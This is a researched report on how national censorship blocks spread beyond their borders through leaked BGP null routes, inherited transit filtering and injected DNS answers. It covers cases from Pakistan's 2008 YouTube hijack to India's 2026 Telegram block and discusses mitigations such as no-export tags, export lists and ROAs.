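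A provider can most reliably stop a block from spreading abroad by keeping it out of BGP. Turkey's 2014 interference with Google's public name server, 8.8.8.8, shows that a provider can divert traffic on a large scale without BGP. Aben (2014), in *A RIPE Atlas View of Internet Meddling in Turkey*, used small measuring devices that volunteers host on their own connections. From about midnight on 29 March, some of the devices in Turkey received replies from 8.8.8.8 in under 10 milliseconds, too quickly for them to have come from outside the country. After the diversion ended on 7 April, a test from Turkey took about 87 milliseconds to reach the real server.

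Aben found no sign in RIPE NCC's route collectors that Turkish networks were attracting traffic for 8.8.8.8 from elsewhere. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, explained that the provider diverted the traffic using its interior routing protocol, which finds paths among a network's own routers and does not exchange routes with other networks. The collectors could have missed a /32 that reached only a few neighbours, but they would almost certainly have recorded a /24 that spread as YouTube's did.

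Turkish providers could still have caused a leak by copying routes from the interior protocol into BGP. A packet filter avoids even that risk. CircleID (2016) suggests more generally that blocking as close as possible to the network's edge, where users connect, may minimise the effect on the rest of the world.

#### Leaving the network

If the provider does use BGP, it can attach a tag, called a community, to the null route. Two of these tags have standard meanings. A router that receives a route tagged "no-export" may share it within its own network but not with other networks. A router that receives one tagged "no-advertise" may use it but not share it with any other router.

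The no-export tag also helps when a government wants several networks to apply one block. In March 2022, the Russian provider RTComm announced a false route for Twitter that spread abroad. Villemez (2022) argues in *Twitter Outage Analysis* that if RTComm meant to block Twitter for Russian users, it could have made a limited announcement of the route to local peers. With a no-export tag, each peer would have used the route without passing it on.

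A tag protects only the route that carries it, so an engineer has to remember to add one for every block, and routers have to preserve it. Sediqi and colleagues found no-export or no-advertise tags on only about 0.5% of the IPv4 prefixes longer than /24 that collectors recorded between 2019 and 2021. This share doesn't measure how often operators use the tags, because a tag that works keeps its route away from the collectors. The archives therefore contain mostly routes whose tags were missing, ignored or lost on the way.

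A provider can avoid relying on a tag for each block by keeping an export list of its own prefixes and those of its customers. Its border routers announce nothing else, so a forgotten tag does no harm, because YouTube's prefix is not on the list. According to Senki, Pakistan Telecom's two major mistakes were omitting a protective tag and not filtering its outbound routes. Either precaution would probably have stopped the route from getting out.

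#### Reaching other networks

Once the route reaches its upstream, the blocking provider depends on other networks to stop it from spreading. PCCW accepted Pakistan Telecom's false route in 2008, and Qrator Labs found that two of the world's largest carriers, Tata and KPN, accepted the Iranian routes in 2018 from customers whose registered lists did not include Telegram's networks. Huston explained that such carelessness is common because a provider that checks its customers' routes thoroughly bears the expense and earns nothing extra from it.

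At the last stage, the outcome depends partly on how the blocked site announces its addresses. In 2008, routers everywhere chose the false /24 over YouTube's shorter /22 prefix. Twitter already announced the same /24 that RTComm falsely originated in 2022, so the two prefixes were equally long. Twitter also connected directly to many large providers, while RTComm connected mostly to Russian ones. Villemez's measurements showed that users in Toronto, Leipzig and Columbus, Ohio, lost access to Twitter, but most users outside Russia kept it. He partly credits Twitter's many connections, which gave much of the world a shorter path to the real site.

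#### Checking the result

After making a change, the provider can look up the blocked prefix in a public route collector. This was already possible in 2008, when RIPE NCC's collectors gathered routes from about 600 peers, stored them in near real time and let anyone query them (RIPE NCC, 2008).

The check can't prevent a leak, because a false route spreads about as fast as the collectors can report it. But it can shorten one considerably if the engineer is ready to withdraw the route. Checking also protects the provider, because a worldwide leak of a busy site's route can overwhelm the network that announced it, according to the IETF survey.

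### The copied-list explanation

An export list stops a block from leaking only if the blocked prefixes are not on it. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, suggests that when India blocked Telegram in June 2026, an engineer at the Indian carrier Reliance Communications (Rcom) added the blocked prefixes to the list by mistake.

The mistake is plausible because announcing a null route is sometimes normal practice. Suppose a provider has assigned pieces of a /16 to thousands of customers and wants to announce the whole block as one prefix. A router generally announces only prefixes for which it has a route, so engineers create a null route for the /16, called a pull-up route, and tag it for announcement to other networks. Traffic for customers still reaches them because it follows more-specific routes. The null route discards only packets for unassigned addresses.

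A pull-up route therefore looks much like a block in the router's configuration. Both consist of a prefix and an instruction to discard its traffic, and they differ mainly in the tag. Bhatia thinks Rcom's engineers probably copied the list of the company's own prefixes and added Telegram's. The new entries would have blocked Telegram inside Rcom as intended, but they would also have included the instruction to announce them to the world.

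This kind of error can defeat both of the provider's precautions against exporting the false route. The route carries a tag that means "announce" instead of one that means "keep". If the provider generates its export list from the same list of prefixes, its border routers also treat the blocked addresses as its own. To guard against this, the provider would need to build its export list from a separate source, such as the address registry's record of the provider's addresses.

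Bhatia's explanation is an informed guess, because Rcom's configuration is not public. He has stronger evidence against malice. Rcom named itself as the origin of Telegram's prefixes, which made the routes easy for other networks to reject. He argues that a deliberate hijacker would have put Telegram's own network at the end of the AS path. This suggests an accident, but it is as consistent with McPherson's two mechanisms as with a copied list.

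Whatever the cause, checking the route collectors would have revealed the leak. Bhatia found that RIPE NCC's collector in London recorded Rcom starting to announce one of the prefixes at 21:44 Indian time. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, publicly accused Rcom at 23:58, more than two hours later. Airtel, another Indian carrier, appeared to be dropping Telegram's traffic at its own routers, and Bhatia reports no leak from its network.

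### Would single addresses have stayed in Pakistan?

If Pakistan Telecom had leaked three /32 routes, one for each address in the regulator's order, the error would probably have gone almost unnoticed abroad. Although no route is more specific than a /32, a router can prefer one only if it has received and accepted it.

The table shows what would probably have happened if Pakistan Telecom had leaked a route with a different prefix length while YouTube announced only its /22.

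| Length of the false route | Effect in Pakistan | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|
| /21 or shorter | None, because YouTube's /22 is more specific | None, for the same reason |
| /22 | Blocks YouTube if the company's routers prefer the false route | Some networks choose the false route and others the true one |
| /23 or /24 | Blocks YouTube | Nearly all networks accept the route and send their traffic to Pakistan |
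| /25 to /32, covering the site's addresses | Blocks YouTube | Most networks never receive the route; those that accept it send their traffic to Pakistan |

The danger is therefore greatest with mid-sized address blocks such as a /24. Routers choose a /24 over the broader announcements of most large sites, and it is the smallest block that networks generally pass on to one another.

Measurements support the claim that longer prefixes don't spread as far. RIPE Labs (2017) announced test prefixes and measured what share of the networks feeding the RouteViews collectors received each one. For prefixes without an entry in a routing registry, 97.8% of the networks received the /24, 9.6% the /25 and 8.1% the /28. The figures for registered prefixes were higher, but they are a worse guide to a leaked block, because a provider has no reason to register a false route it makes for internal use. Sediqi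 and colleagues extended their 2021 test to a /32 and found that longer prefixes were less likely to spread.

Small routes evidently leak by accident all the time, and few people notice. Sediqi and colleagues found that by the end of 2021, the collectors' data included more than 100,000 IPv4 prefixes longer than /24, about a tenth of the total. The most common sizes were /31 and /32, and the researchers concluded that many were probably internal routes that had escaped by mistake. The vast majority of these prefixes reached ten or fewer of the networks that feed the collectors.

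There are exceptions at every size. Some long prefixes reached hundreds of collector peers and stayed visible for a year. Prehn (2023) notes in *Smaller than a /24 for BGP?* that some networks, including the large carrier NTT, accept such routes for their own use but do not redistribute them. If the blocking provider's upstream did this, the leak would still harm the upstream's customers. Another major transit network told Sediqi and colleagues that it began accepting prefixes as long as /28 in 2020, though it would still have refused a /32. Networks also commonly accept /32s sent as blackhole requests, so if a provider attached the wrong tag to its block, networks abroad could carry it out.

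PCCW's policy on long prefixes in 2008 is unknown. It failed to check whether Pakistan Telecom held the addresses it announced, but it may well have limited prefix length, which is a separate and simpler check. Even if PCCW had accepted the three /32s, most networks beyond it would probably have refused them.

A provider may still have reasons to block a /24 instead of a /32. A site can evade a /32 block by moving to the next address, but it must move further to evade a /24. If the /24 leaks, the site can at least compete for its traffic, as YouTube did. A leaked /32 would reach far fewer networks, but the site could do almost nothing to recover its traffic on those that accepted it, because it could not announce anything more specific than a single address and most networks would refuse a /32 of its own.

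## Which later national blocks leaked, and how far did they reach?

Published accounts describe at least seven national blocks that leaked abroad after 2008: two in Iran and one each in Myanmar, Russia, Iraq, Brazil and India. None appears to have cut off as much of the world as Pakistan Telecom's did. All the IPv4 prefixes that investigators published were /24s or larger, so the usual limit on prefix length could not stop them.

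Doug Madory has analysed most of these leaks for Kentik, an American company that monitors Internet traffic. In *When Local Blocks Go Global* (2026), he calls such incidents "intentional, but also accidental".

Services also now have a defence that YouTube lacked. They can publish a route origin authorisation (ROA), a signed record of which AS may originate a prefix. Networks that use route origin validation (ROV) reject routes that conflict with the ROA.

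| Date | Block | False routes | Had the target signed them? | Duration | Known reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2008 | Pakistan Telecom, YouTube | 208.65.153.0/24 | No | Just over 2 hours | 97 of the 170 networks that Renesys observed; users in much of the world |
| From 5 January 2017 | TCI (Iran), 256 websites | Many, probably including 206.125.164.0/24 | Not reported | More than 24 hours | Customers of carriers in Russia, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia |
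| 30 July 2018 | TCI (Iran), Telegram | Three Telegram prefixes, among others | Not reported | About 1 hour | Two of the largest carriers passed the routes on; no count of users |
| 5 February 2021 | Campana Mythic (Myanmar), Twitter | 104.244.42.0/24 | No | 3 hours 7 minutes | Some users in the region, through networks in Singapore and Vietnam |
| 28 March 2022 | RTComm (Russia), Twitter | 104.244.42.0/24 | Yes | About 45 minutes | Some users in Europe and North America |
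| 5 August 2023 | AS208293 (Iraq), Telegram | Ten prefixes | At least some | Not reported | No reported loss of service |
| 2024 | AS263276 (Brazil), X | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Other networks filtered almost all of it |
| 16 June 2026 | Rcom (India), Telegram | 91.108.4.0/22 and others | Yes | At least 13 hours | 1.6% of Kentik's sources for the /22; some users in several countries |

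### Iran, 2017 and 2018

In January 2017 Iran's state telecoms company, TCI, was ordered to block 256 websites, many of them pornographic. It used false routes, which carriers in Russia, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia adopted, according to IBTimes' *Iran blocked 256 porn websites and has somehow stopped worldwide users*. Those carriers' customers saw blank pages. The Next Web's *Iran hates porn so much it broke the Internet in Hong Kong* (2017) dates the start to Thursday 5 January.

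Providers abroad took more than 24 hours to realise what was happening, according to IBTimes. Some of the delay may be because the targets were pornographic sites, which few people would call a carrier about. When YouTube disappeared in 2008, operators around the world telephoned PCCW at once.

False routes were still spreading six days later, on 11 January, when Mauch (2017) warned the NANOG list in *OmanTel hijacking of IP space* that the Omani carrier Omantel kept announcing hijacked addresses to its peers. He linked to an analysis of the Iranian leak and gave 206.125.164.0/24 as an example. All nine routes to that block at a RouteViews collector led through Omantel to AS12880, an Iranian network. AS12880 had repeated its own number about ten times in the path, but the extra length made no difference at the collector, which had no competing route to the block.

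Almost all of the nine paths ended in AS65050, a private number that operators may use only inside their own networks. The route was therefore probably intended for internal use, which suggests that the leak was an accident. However, IBTimes reported that nobody knew whether Iran had meant to block the sites abroad. Mauch pointed out that other networks could reduce such leaks by rejecting any path that contained a private number.

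TCI's leak of Telegram's prefixes on 30 July 2018 lasted about an hour. Global Voices' *Iran’s telecommunications company illegally rerouted Telegram app traffic* (2018) reports that the app failed even for Iranians who used virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN relays a user's traffic through another computer, usually abroad, so the failure suggests that the false routes had reached foreign networks too.

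Iranians disagreed about the cause. The telecommunications minister, Mohammad Javad Azari Jahromi, said TCI had been reorganising its network in Shiraz and Bushehr between 4 and 6 that morning. He promised a heavy fine if an investigation confirmed the misdeed, "whether intentional or not". Hamid Kashfi, a security expert, thought an accident very unlikely because blocking Telegram was a strategic matter for Iran. He said governments usually do such things deliberately and then call them accidents.

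The leaked routes fit the minister's account better. Qrator Labs found that they included routes for unrelated networks, some of them Iranian, which a company trying to cut off Telegram abroad had no reason to include. Iran had also ordered a block of Telegram three months earlier, so TCI's routers probably already held null routes for it, and a careless reorganisation could have leaked them.

### Twitter's prefix in Myanmar and Russia

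Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Four days later the Ministry of Transport and Communications told mobile networks and Internet providers to block Twitter and Instagram, according to Internet Society's *Did someone try to hijack Twitter?* (2021). At 15:51 UTC that day, the provider Campana Mythic (AS136168) began announcing 104.244.42.0/24. Twitter originated about 91 IPv4 prefixes, and this was the one that held twitter.com's addresses. Campana withdrew the route at 18:58.

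The route leaked at an Internet exchange, a site where many networks connect directly. The Internet Society identified five networks that accepted it from Campana, and Kentik's data showed a little Twitter traffic from outside Myanmar heading to Campana. In *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar*, Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues (2021) traced the route to operators in Singapore and Vietnam, which passed it on. They also learned privately that the leak was an accident. Myanmar is the only one of these cases with any such confirmation.

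Twitter had not signed any of its routes. The Internet Society concludes that most providers rejected Campana's route because it conflicted with an older safeguard, an entry in a public routing registry that listed Twitter as the prefix's origin. Some probably did, but a route leaked at an exchange might never have reached many of the networks that seemed to reject it.

Thirteen months later, on 28 March 2022, the Russian provider RTComm (AS8342) originated the same /24 prefix from 12:05 to 12:50 UTC, as Madory (2022) reports in *BGP hijack of Twitter by Russian ISP*. Russia was restricting social media at the time, after its invasion of Ukraine. According to the Internet Society's *Lesson Learned* (2022), the route spread through only one of RTComm's neighbours, the large Russian carrier MTS, while the others filtered it.

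MTS, another Russian company, also seems to have been blocking Twitter. Its routers in Moscow held /32 routes to individual Twitter addresses, and these routes came from a private AS number. Only the /24 that RTComm apparently used to block Twitter is known to have spread.

Every attempt to connect failed for the users in Toronto, Leipzig and Columbus who lost Twitter. Villemez found that Columbus recovered well before RTComm withdrew the route, because the local provider, eNET, stopped using it. Other affected places recovered only after the withdrawal.

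### Did signing the prefix make the difference?

Twitter signed a ROA for 104.244.42.0/24 on 25 November 2021, more than nine months after the first leak and four months before the second. The two leaks therefore come close to an experiment on the ROA's effect. The false routes covered the same addresses, had the same length and competed with the same true route, but only the second conflicted with a ROA.

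The best evidence that the ROA helped comes from Twitter. In *Iraq Blocks Telegram, Leaks Blackhole BGP Routes* (2023), Madory recalls a Twitter network engineer telling him that the company had seen significantly less disruption to its traffic in the Russian leak than in the Myanmar one, and that it believed the ROA was responsible. This is more impressive because the Russian leak fell in the European afternoon and the American morning, while the Myanmar leak began shortly before midnight in Singapore, when many people in the region were going to bed. But this is an anecdote, and Twitter published no figures to support it.

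Routing records do not clearly show that the Russian leak spread less than the Myanmar one. Madory found that the Russian route propagated only slightly less. The Internet Society's published extracts seem to show it spreading further, with 20 networks showing the Russian route and five showing the Myanmar one, but the extracts come from different collectors. A fair count would use the same collectors for both leaks and allow for how many European networks feed them, because networks near Russia were more likely to receive RTComm's route.

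Several other things differed between the two leaks:

- **Position.** Campana leaked its route at an exchange in Asia, whereas RTComm's passed through MTS, a very well-connected carrier. Madory considers the two hard to compare for this reason.
- **Filtering elsewhere.** A ROA has no effect unless other networks check it. If more networks had started checking by 2022, the comparison measures their work along with Twitter's.
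- **Duration.** RTComm withdrew its route after 45 minutes and Campana after three hours. A ROA does not make the hijacker withdraw sooner, so only the disruption at a given moment is a fair measure.

Villemez partly credits Twitter's many direct connections for the limited damage in 2022. Those connections could explain why neither leak spread worldwide, but they explain the difference between the two leaks only if Twitter had added many more in the year between them.

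On 8 February 2021, three days after the Twitter leak, Campana announced 1.32.58.0/24, which conflicted with a ROA. The Internet Society counted three networks that accepted this route, compared with five for Twitter's unsigned prefix. Campana originated both routes, so its position in the network doesn't explain the difference, but the difference is only two networks. One of the three was also the legitimate holder of the addresses, so Campana may have had its permission.

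The ROA probably reduced the harm to Twitter's users in 2022, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### Iraq and Brazil

Iraq's leak included both signed and unsigned routes. In August 2023 the government blocked Telegram, citing the need to protect Iraqis' personal data after a leak of confidential information. At 13:52 UTC on 5 August, AS208293 began originating ten prefixes, nine of which Telegram used. AS208293 is a government network that links the country's telecoms companies to foreign transit providers, and all Iraqi traffic outside the Kurdistan region passes through it. A block there covers most of the country, but any false route the network exports goes straight to international carriers.

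Madory compared two of the ten. Telegram had a ROA for 149.154.160.0/22 and was announcing it, and nearly every network in Kentik's data kept treating Telegram as its origin. The larger block around it, 149.154.160.0/20, had no ROA, and Iraq's route to it spread worldwide. Both Iraqi announcements came from the same network at the same time, so neither the network's position nor the date can explain the difference.

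The two prefixes also differed in whether they faced a competing route, however. Telegram's own route competed with the false /22, which would therefore have lost at many networks even without a ROA, while no one else was announcing the /20. Isolating the ROA's effect would have required Iraq to announce two prefixes that both faced a competing route, only one of which had a ROA.

The false /20 spread worldwide but probably cut nobody off, because routers that held Telegram's more-specific routes kept using them. No one reported losing Telegram outside Iraq. Madory attributed this partly to Telegram's ROAs, though he later wrote that it was impossible to know for sure.

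Brazil's leak attracted even less notice. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court ordered providers to block X, formerly Twitter. OONI's *Brazil blocked Twitter/X*, based on tests that volunteers run on their own connections, found the block on more than 25 networks between 31 August and 11 October. Some networks interfered with name lookups, and others blocked IP addresses. One provider, AS263276, used a false route and leaked it abroad, where other networks filtered almost all of it. Madory suggests this filtering is why few people have heard of the incident.

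### India blocks Telegram

The Indian block arose from NEET, a medical entrance exam. On 12 May 2026 the National Testing Agency cancelled the exam taken nine days earlier, after confirming that the question paper had leaked, allegedly through Telegram groups, and set a new one for 21 June. Telegram channels with names such as "PAPER LEAKED NEET" then began demanding money from students and parents for what they said was the new paper.

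On 16 June the IT ministry, acting on the agency's recommendation, ordered a nationwide block of Telegram until 22 June under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act. In *India*, Fatimah (2026) reports that the government argued the channels were defrauding candidates even if the questions were fake. The government also told Telegram to disable the editing of posted messages until 30 June. With editing, someone could post an innocent message before an exam, insert the real questions afterwards and appear to have had the paper in advance.

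Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, objected that the order punished more than 150 million Indian users instead of the people who had leaked the paper. ThePrint reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argued that Section 69A permits blocking specific information but not a whole platform. Telegram challenged the order in the Delhi High Court, which dismissed the case on 19 June and held that the measures were proportionate.

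Providers carried out the order in different ways. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) reports that Reliance Jio and two other networks returned false addresses for telegram.org. Vodafone Idea and Tatanet appeared to let users connect to Telegram's servers, then cut the connection while encryption was being set up. *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config* (Bhatia, 2026) says that past Indian blocks had worked mostly through name servers, but that this time the government also asked providers to drop traffic to Telegram's IP addresses. Telegram was easy to block this way because it has its own AS numbers and prefixes, so a provider could drop its traffic without affecting other services.

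Reliance Communications (Rcom, AS18101) used false routes. The main events, in UTC, were as follows:

| Time on 16 June (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:17 | Rcom begins to originate several of Telegram's prefixes, including 91.108.4.0/22 |
| Later that day | Telegram announces more-specific routes and recovers its traffic |
| 16:14 | Rcom begins to originate the more-specific prefixes too |
| 18:28 | Durov publicly accuses Reliance |
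| 20:17 | Bhatia finds that one false route survives only inside India, while some others remain visible more widely |

Telegram responded as YouTube had in 2008, and this worked better at first. Telegram was announcing blocks as large as a /22, so it could divide them into smaller ones that most networks would still accept. Rcom then announced the same smaller blocks, which made the true and false routes equally specific again, and some traffic flowed back to India. Twitter could not have responded as Telegram did in 2021 or 2022, because its prefix was already a /24.

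Only 1.6% of the networks that send routes to Kentik saw Rcom's version of 91.108.4.0/22. Madory attributes the low figure to Telegram's ROAs, which allowed most international carriers to reject the route. Rcom's transit provider FLAG and the Indian carriers Airtel and Tata Communications did not reject it. He believes the leak would have stayed in India if all three had done so.

Airtel's weak filtering had already been visible on 28 May, less than three weeks earlier, when another network learned 1,334 prefixes from Tata and leaked them to Airtel, which accepted them. In *Indian backbones need AS_PATH filters* (2026), Bhatia cites a Qrator Labs report that the leak lasted about five minutes and its propagation peaked at 68%. The leak did not change the routes' origin, so a ROA could not have stopped it. By the autumn, Bhatia reported that Airtel was about to start rejecting routes that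 conflict with ROAs.

Durov said millions of people outside India were affected, including users in the United Arab Emirates. Kentik's traffic data show that Rcom captured a small portion of Telegram's global traffic. Both could be true, because a small share of Telegram's users could still be millions of people, but no one has published a count. Bhatia notes that networks that learn a prefix directly from Telegram would not normally have been affected.

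### Did Rcom mean to disrupt Telegram abroad?

Durov called the leak sabotage, writing on X that it seemed intentional because Reliance had "ignored multiple reports", according to South First's *Telegram founder accuses Reliance of resorting to BGP hijacking* (2026). He also suggested as a motive that Meta, which owns Telegram's rival WhatsApp, held part of Reliance.

The alleged motive depends on confusing two companies. Meta has a minority stake in Reliance Jio, a telecoms company whose AS number differs from that of Reliance Communications. Jio denies any part in such an incident, according to Business Today's *Reliance Jio denies Telegram founder Pavel Durov's BGP hijacking allegations* (2026). The false routes came from Reliance Communications, which was insolvent and had not commented, as Outlook Business reported.

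When asked for technical evidence, Durov posted screenshots of a public list of the prefixes that AS18101 was announcing, with Telegram's highlighted, according to The Wire (2026). The screenshots are good evidence that Rcom hijacked the prefixes, but they don't show why.

Pranesh Prakash, a technology-policy researcher, confirmed the hijack but blamed incompetence, not sabotage, and said he had seen "zero evidence" of intent. He thought Rcom had tried to redirect Telegram's traffic inside India and had misconfigured its filters. Bhatia also considered the incident a "fat finger mistake", partly because Rcom made no attempt to disguise the routes' origin. Madory wrote that Rcom's hijack of the more-specific routes "makes the intentionality pretty clear", meaning that Rcom hijacked them deliberately, but he too thought it had probably not wanted the routes to leave India.

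The events at 16:14 are the strongest point in Durov's favour, because Rcom's response to Telegram's countermeasure can look like a fight for traffic around the world. But Rcom also needed to respond to keep its block working at home, since Telegram's more-specific routes would have carried Rcom's own customers' traffic past the original block once they reached its network. An engineer who noticed that Telegram worked again in India would have added the new prefixes to the block. A script that regularly looked up and blocked Telegram's prefixes would have done the same without anyone making a decision.

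Other Indian networks made similar announcements, which also weighs against sabotage. Four days after the leak, Bhatia found Tata Teleservices and Lightstorm originating Telegram's IPv6 prefixes, but saw little sign that the routes had spread beyond their customers and smaller peers. He suspected that the companies had reused a system built to discard attack traffic. A shared government order explains similar announcements by several companies in the same week far better than one company's rivalry with Telegram does. The routes could still have disrupted Telegram in Nepal, where it was legal, because Lightstorm has customers there whose routers might have preferred its short path.

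If Rcom released its router configuration and change log, they would probably show how the leak happened. A rule written specifically to send Telegram's prefixes to foreign neighbours would point to sabotage, while a general list of routes that Rcom's routers announced to everyone would point to a mistake if it included those prefixes. The company's email would help test Durov's other claim. If engineers read reports of trouble abroad and left the routes up for hours, they knowingly allowed the harm to continue, even if they had not planned it.

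Public data can test the charge only indirectly. If Rcom had announced prefixes that served only users in other countries, that would suggest a foreign target, because blocking them would not have helped enforce the Indian order. Tests from inside Rcom's network could also show whether its customers remained blocked after the false routes disappeared abroad. If they did, Rcom had never needed to export the routes, but that result would fit both an engineer correcting an error and a saboteur giving in to public pressure.

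On the available evidence, Rcom intended to block Telegram but probably not to disrupt it abroad. It is less clear how soon the company learned of the damage, because Durov made his accusation 11 hours after the first false routes and did not publish the earlier reports.

### Leaks that nobody noticed

This list of seven later cases is almost certainly incomplete. A leak becomes news when users lose a famous service, so leaks that other networks stop from spreading tend to go unnoticed. Brazil's leak is on the list only because a specialist looked for it, and the Indian IPv6 routes were discovered because Bhatia was already investigating Telegram's prefixes. Madory also mentions a leaked block in Ukraine but gives no details.

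Well-known services are also easier to monitor. YouTube, Twitter and Telegram all announced their own prefixes, and their engineers could see when traffic fell. A small website usually shares its addresses with others and has nobody watching its routes. Iran's 2017 leak affected such sites and became known because it covered 256 of them at once.

The record also depends on a few observers. Renesys compiled the best timeline of the 2008 hijack, and Madory led analysis at the company's successors before he joined Kentik. Much of what is known about the leaks from 2021 onwards comes from Kentik's data. A false route could easily have gone unrecorded if it did not reach Madory's sources or came while he was busy with something else.

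This bias makes the typical leak look more harmful than it probably is. It also hides successes, because the press has nothing to report when a service has signed its routes and suffers no outage. The number of known cases therefore cannot show whether leaked blocks are becoming more or less common.

Explanations of the contained leaks that do come to light have the opposite bias. The Internet Society and Madory both urge networks to adopt origin checks and present these incidents as evidence that the checks work. They are probably right about India, where most carriers rejected a route that conflicted with a ROA. But a leak can also stay small because it starts in a poorly connected network or competes with a shorter path, and no one publicizes those cases as successes.

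## How can a national block affect other countries without a false route?

A block can also affect other countries even when every route names the true origin. Most filters act on all traffic that passes through them, wherever it comes from, so a filter in one country can act on traffic between two others. The filter may discard the traffic, return a block page or send a false reply to a name lookup.

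### Filters inherited from a transit provider

A national block can affect users in a neighbouring country if their network buys transit from a company in the blocking country. When the government orders that company to block a list of sites, the company installs equipment that reads requests as they cross its network. If a user of the foreign network asks for a listed site, the equipment intercepts the request on its way to the real server and returns a block page or cuts the connection. The user can't reach the site, although nobody in their own country ordered a block.

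*Routing Gone Wild* (2012), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, documents a case in Oman in June 2012. Researchers used public proxies and volunteers in the country to test several hundred web addresses on the network of the operator Omantel. Omantel showed its own block page for material banned in Oman, but 41 addresses returned a different page, which referred to India's regulator, the Department of Telecommunications. None of the 41 returned that page in Toronto.

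A request from Oman for mastmag.com, a music and film site hosted in the United States, passed through the Indian carrier Bharti Airtel. Many of the 41 addresses offered Bollywood films or Indian and Pakistani music, which Oman had not been known to block. Airtel was probably acting as a transit provider for at least some of Omantel's traffic to the United States, since a peer would not normally carry that traffic, although Citizen Lab describes the two companies as peers.

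The Indian page appeared consistently until 24 June, disappeared on 25 and 27 June, and returned for many of the addresses on 28 June. On 22 June the Madras High Court had told Indian providers to block individual pages instead of whole sites, so its ruling may have briefly restored access in Oman. Or Omantel's traffic may have taken another path for a few days. In either case, Omani users could do little to challenge the block.

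Earlier research had found similar cases in Central Asia. In 2009 several news and blogging sites were unreachable in Kyrgyzstan because KyrgyzTelecom bought service from Kazakhstan's state provider, which blocked them. In 2004 an Uzbek provider that bought connectivity from China Telecom filtered much the same content as China.

*Towards a Comprehensive Understanding of Russian Transit Censorship* (Ortwein, Bock and Levin, 2023) describes sending requests for facebook.com, which Russia blocks, to every IP address in 18 countries around Russia. The researchers never completed the connections, so a real server should not have returned a page. Any page that came back probably came from filtering equipment along the way, and the researchers compared it with known Russian block pages.

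The researchers found Russian filtering on the way to at least some addresses in nine countries: Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Lithuania, South Korea, Tajikistan and Ukraine. They traced it to seven Russian networks. Lantern's summary, which appears to be based on another version of the paper, omits Georgia and lists eight countries and six networks.

The filtering affected few addresses in most of these countries. The carrier Vimpelcom filtered traffic to fewer than 1,000 addresses in each of the eight countries it affected, but Miranda-Media filtered traffic to about 16,000 addresses in Ukraine. Ortwein and colleagues think this is probably because Ukrainian traffic was recently rerouted through Russian networks. Russia may well have wanted its filters to apply in the territory it occupied and whose traffic it rerouted.

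The scans came from the United States, Australia and Japan, so they show what happened when outsiders tried to reach these countries, and only indirectly what people there experienced. However, users in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine have regularly reported seeing Russian block pages. The researchers consider their counts a lower bound because they looked only for block pages and tested few paths.

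Lipphardt, Tashiro and Fontugne (2025), in *1-800-Censorship*, looked for the same effect from the users' side, using OONI's volunteer tests from February 2025. They checked whether neighbouring networks in other countries also blocked popular web addresses that the Russian networks almost always blocked. They list 20 suspected cases, from the Netherlands to Vietnam. One is Pakistan Telecom's AS17557, where tests of 74 web addresses returned block pages 8% of the time on average.

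These cases are weaker evidence than the 2023 scans. The researchers excluded a web address if other networks in the same country blocked it at least 90% of the time, so an address that only some domestic providers blocked could remain in the data. Pakistan and Egypt, both on the list, block many sites themselves. The results, which Lipphardt and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that Russian filters still affected users abroad in early 2025, but do not prove it for any one network.

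In *A Churn for the Better* (2017), Cho, Nithyanand and colleagues identified 65 networks that censored traffic, including 24 whose filtering affected other countries. Most of those countries were in the same region as the censor, but China's filtering reached much further. One network in Hangzhou affected 49 others in 21 countries.

### Forged answers to name lookups

China's filters can affect other countries partly because they interfere with the Domain Name System. A user's computer sends its lookups to a resolver, usually run by the user's Internet provider. A resolver with nothing stored asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for the name's ending, such as .de, and those refer it to the site's own name servers. Resolvers have traditionally sent the full name at every step, although a root server needs only the ending.

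Chinese filters check passing DNS queries for blocked domain names and send back forged replies with false addresses. The real query continues to its destination, but the forged reply usually arrives first and the resolver accepts it. The resolver then stores the false address and gives it to everyone who looks up that name until the stored entry expires.

*The Collateral Damage of Internet Censorship by DNS Injection* (Sparks, Neo and colleagues, 2012) describes how an American user can lose access to a German site, epochtimes.de, in this way. If an American resolver's query to the .de servers crosses China, the resolver may store a false address, even if the path from the user to the website avoids China.

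The researchers, who published under pseudonyms, first looked for the filters. From a server in the United States, they sent queries for ten well-known sites to about 14 million addresses that ran no name server, one in each /24 block. Any reply was therefore probably forged, and queries to about 389,000 of the addresses drew replies. To find where on the path the forgeries began, they then limited how many routers each query could cross. All the filters they located were in 39 Chinese ASes.

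The researchers then tested 43,842 resolvers outside the censored networks, in 173 countries. They queried each for nonexistent names, such as www.facebook.com followed by a random ending. A root server would reply that the ending did not exist, but a Chinese filter would detect the Facebook part and return an address. They could also test the path to the servers for a real ending, such as .de, by putting the random text before that ending.

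| Where the resolver's query was going | Resolvers that received forged answers |
|---|---|
| Root servers | 1 |
| Servers for 16 endings outside China, chiefly .de and .kr | 11,573 (26.4%) |
| Name servers of 82 popular sites | 99 (0.2%) |

Forged answers reached 11,579 resolvers in 109 countries and territories on at least one path. The share of resolvers affected was 79% in South Korea and 24% in the United States. These figures overstate how often lookups failed, because a resolver counted as affected even if only one domain ending was exposed, and the filters forged answers only for names that China blocked. Still, forged answers could reach a large share of the world's resolvers without a routing mistake.

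### Root servers in Beijing and Guangzhou

The best-known cases involve root servers, although Sparks and colleagues found that the paths to them were rarely affected. Most of the 13 root servers, lettered A to M, consist of many copies around the world that share an address. Each copy's host network announces the same prefix, and BGP determines which copy a resolver reaches. Some copies are meant to serve only one country. If the route to such a copy in China leaks, foreign resolvers may send it queries through Chinese filters. The leaked route has the correct origin, so a ROA cannot stop it.

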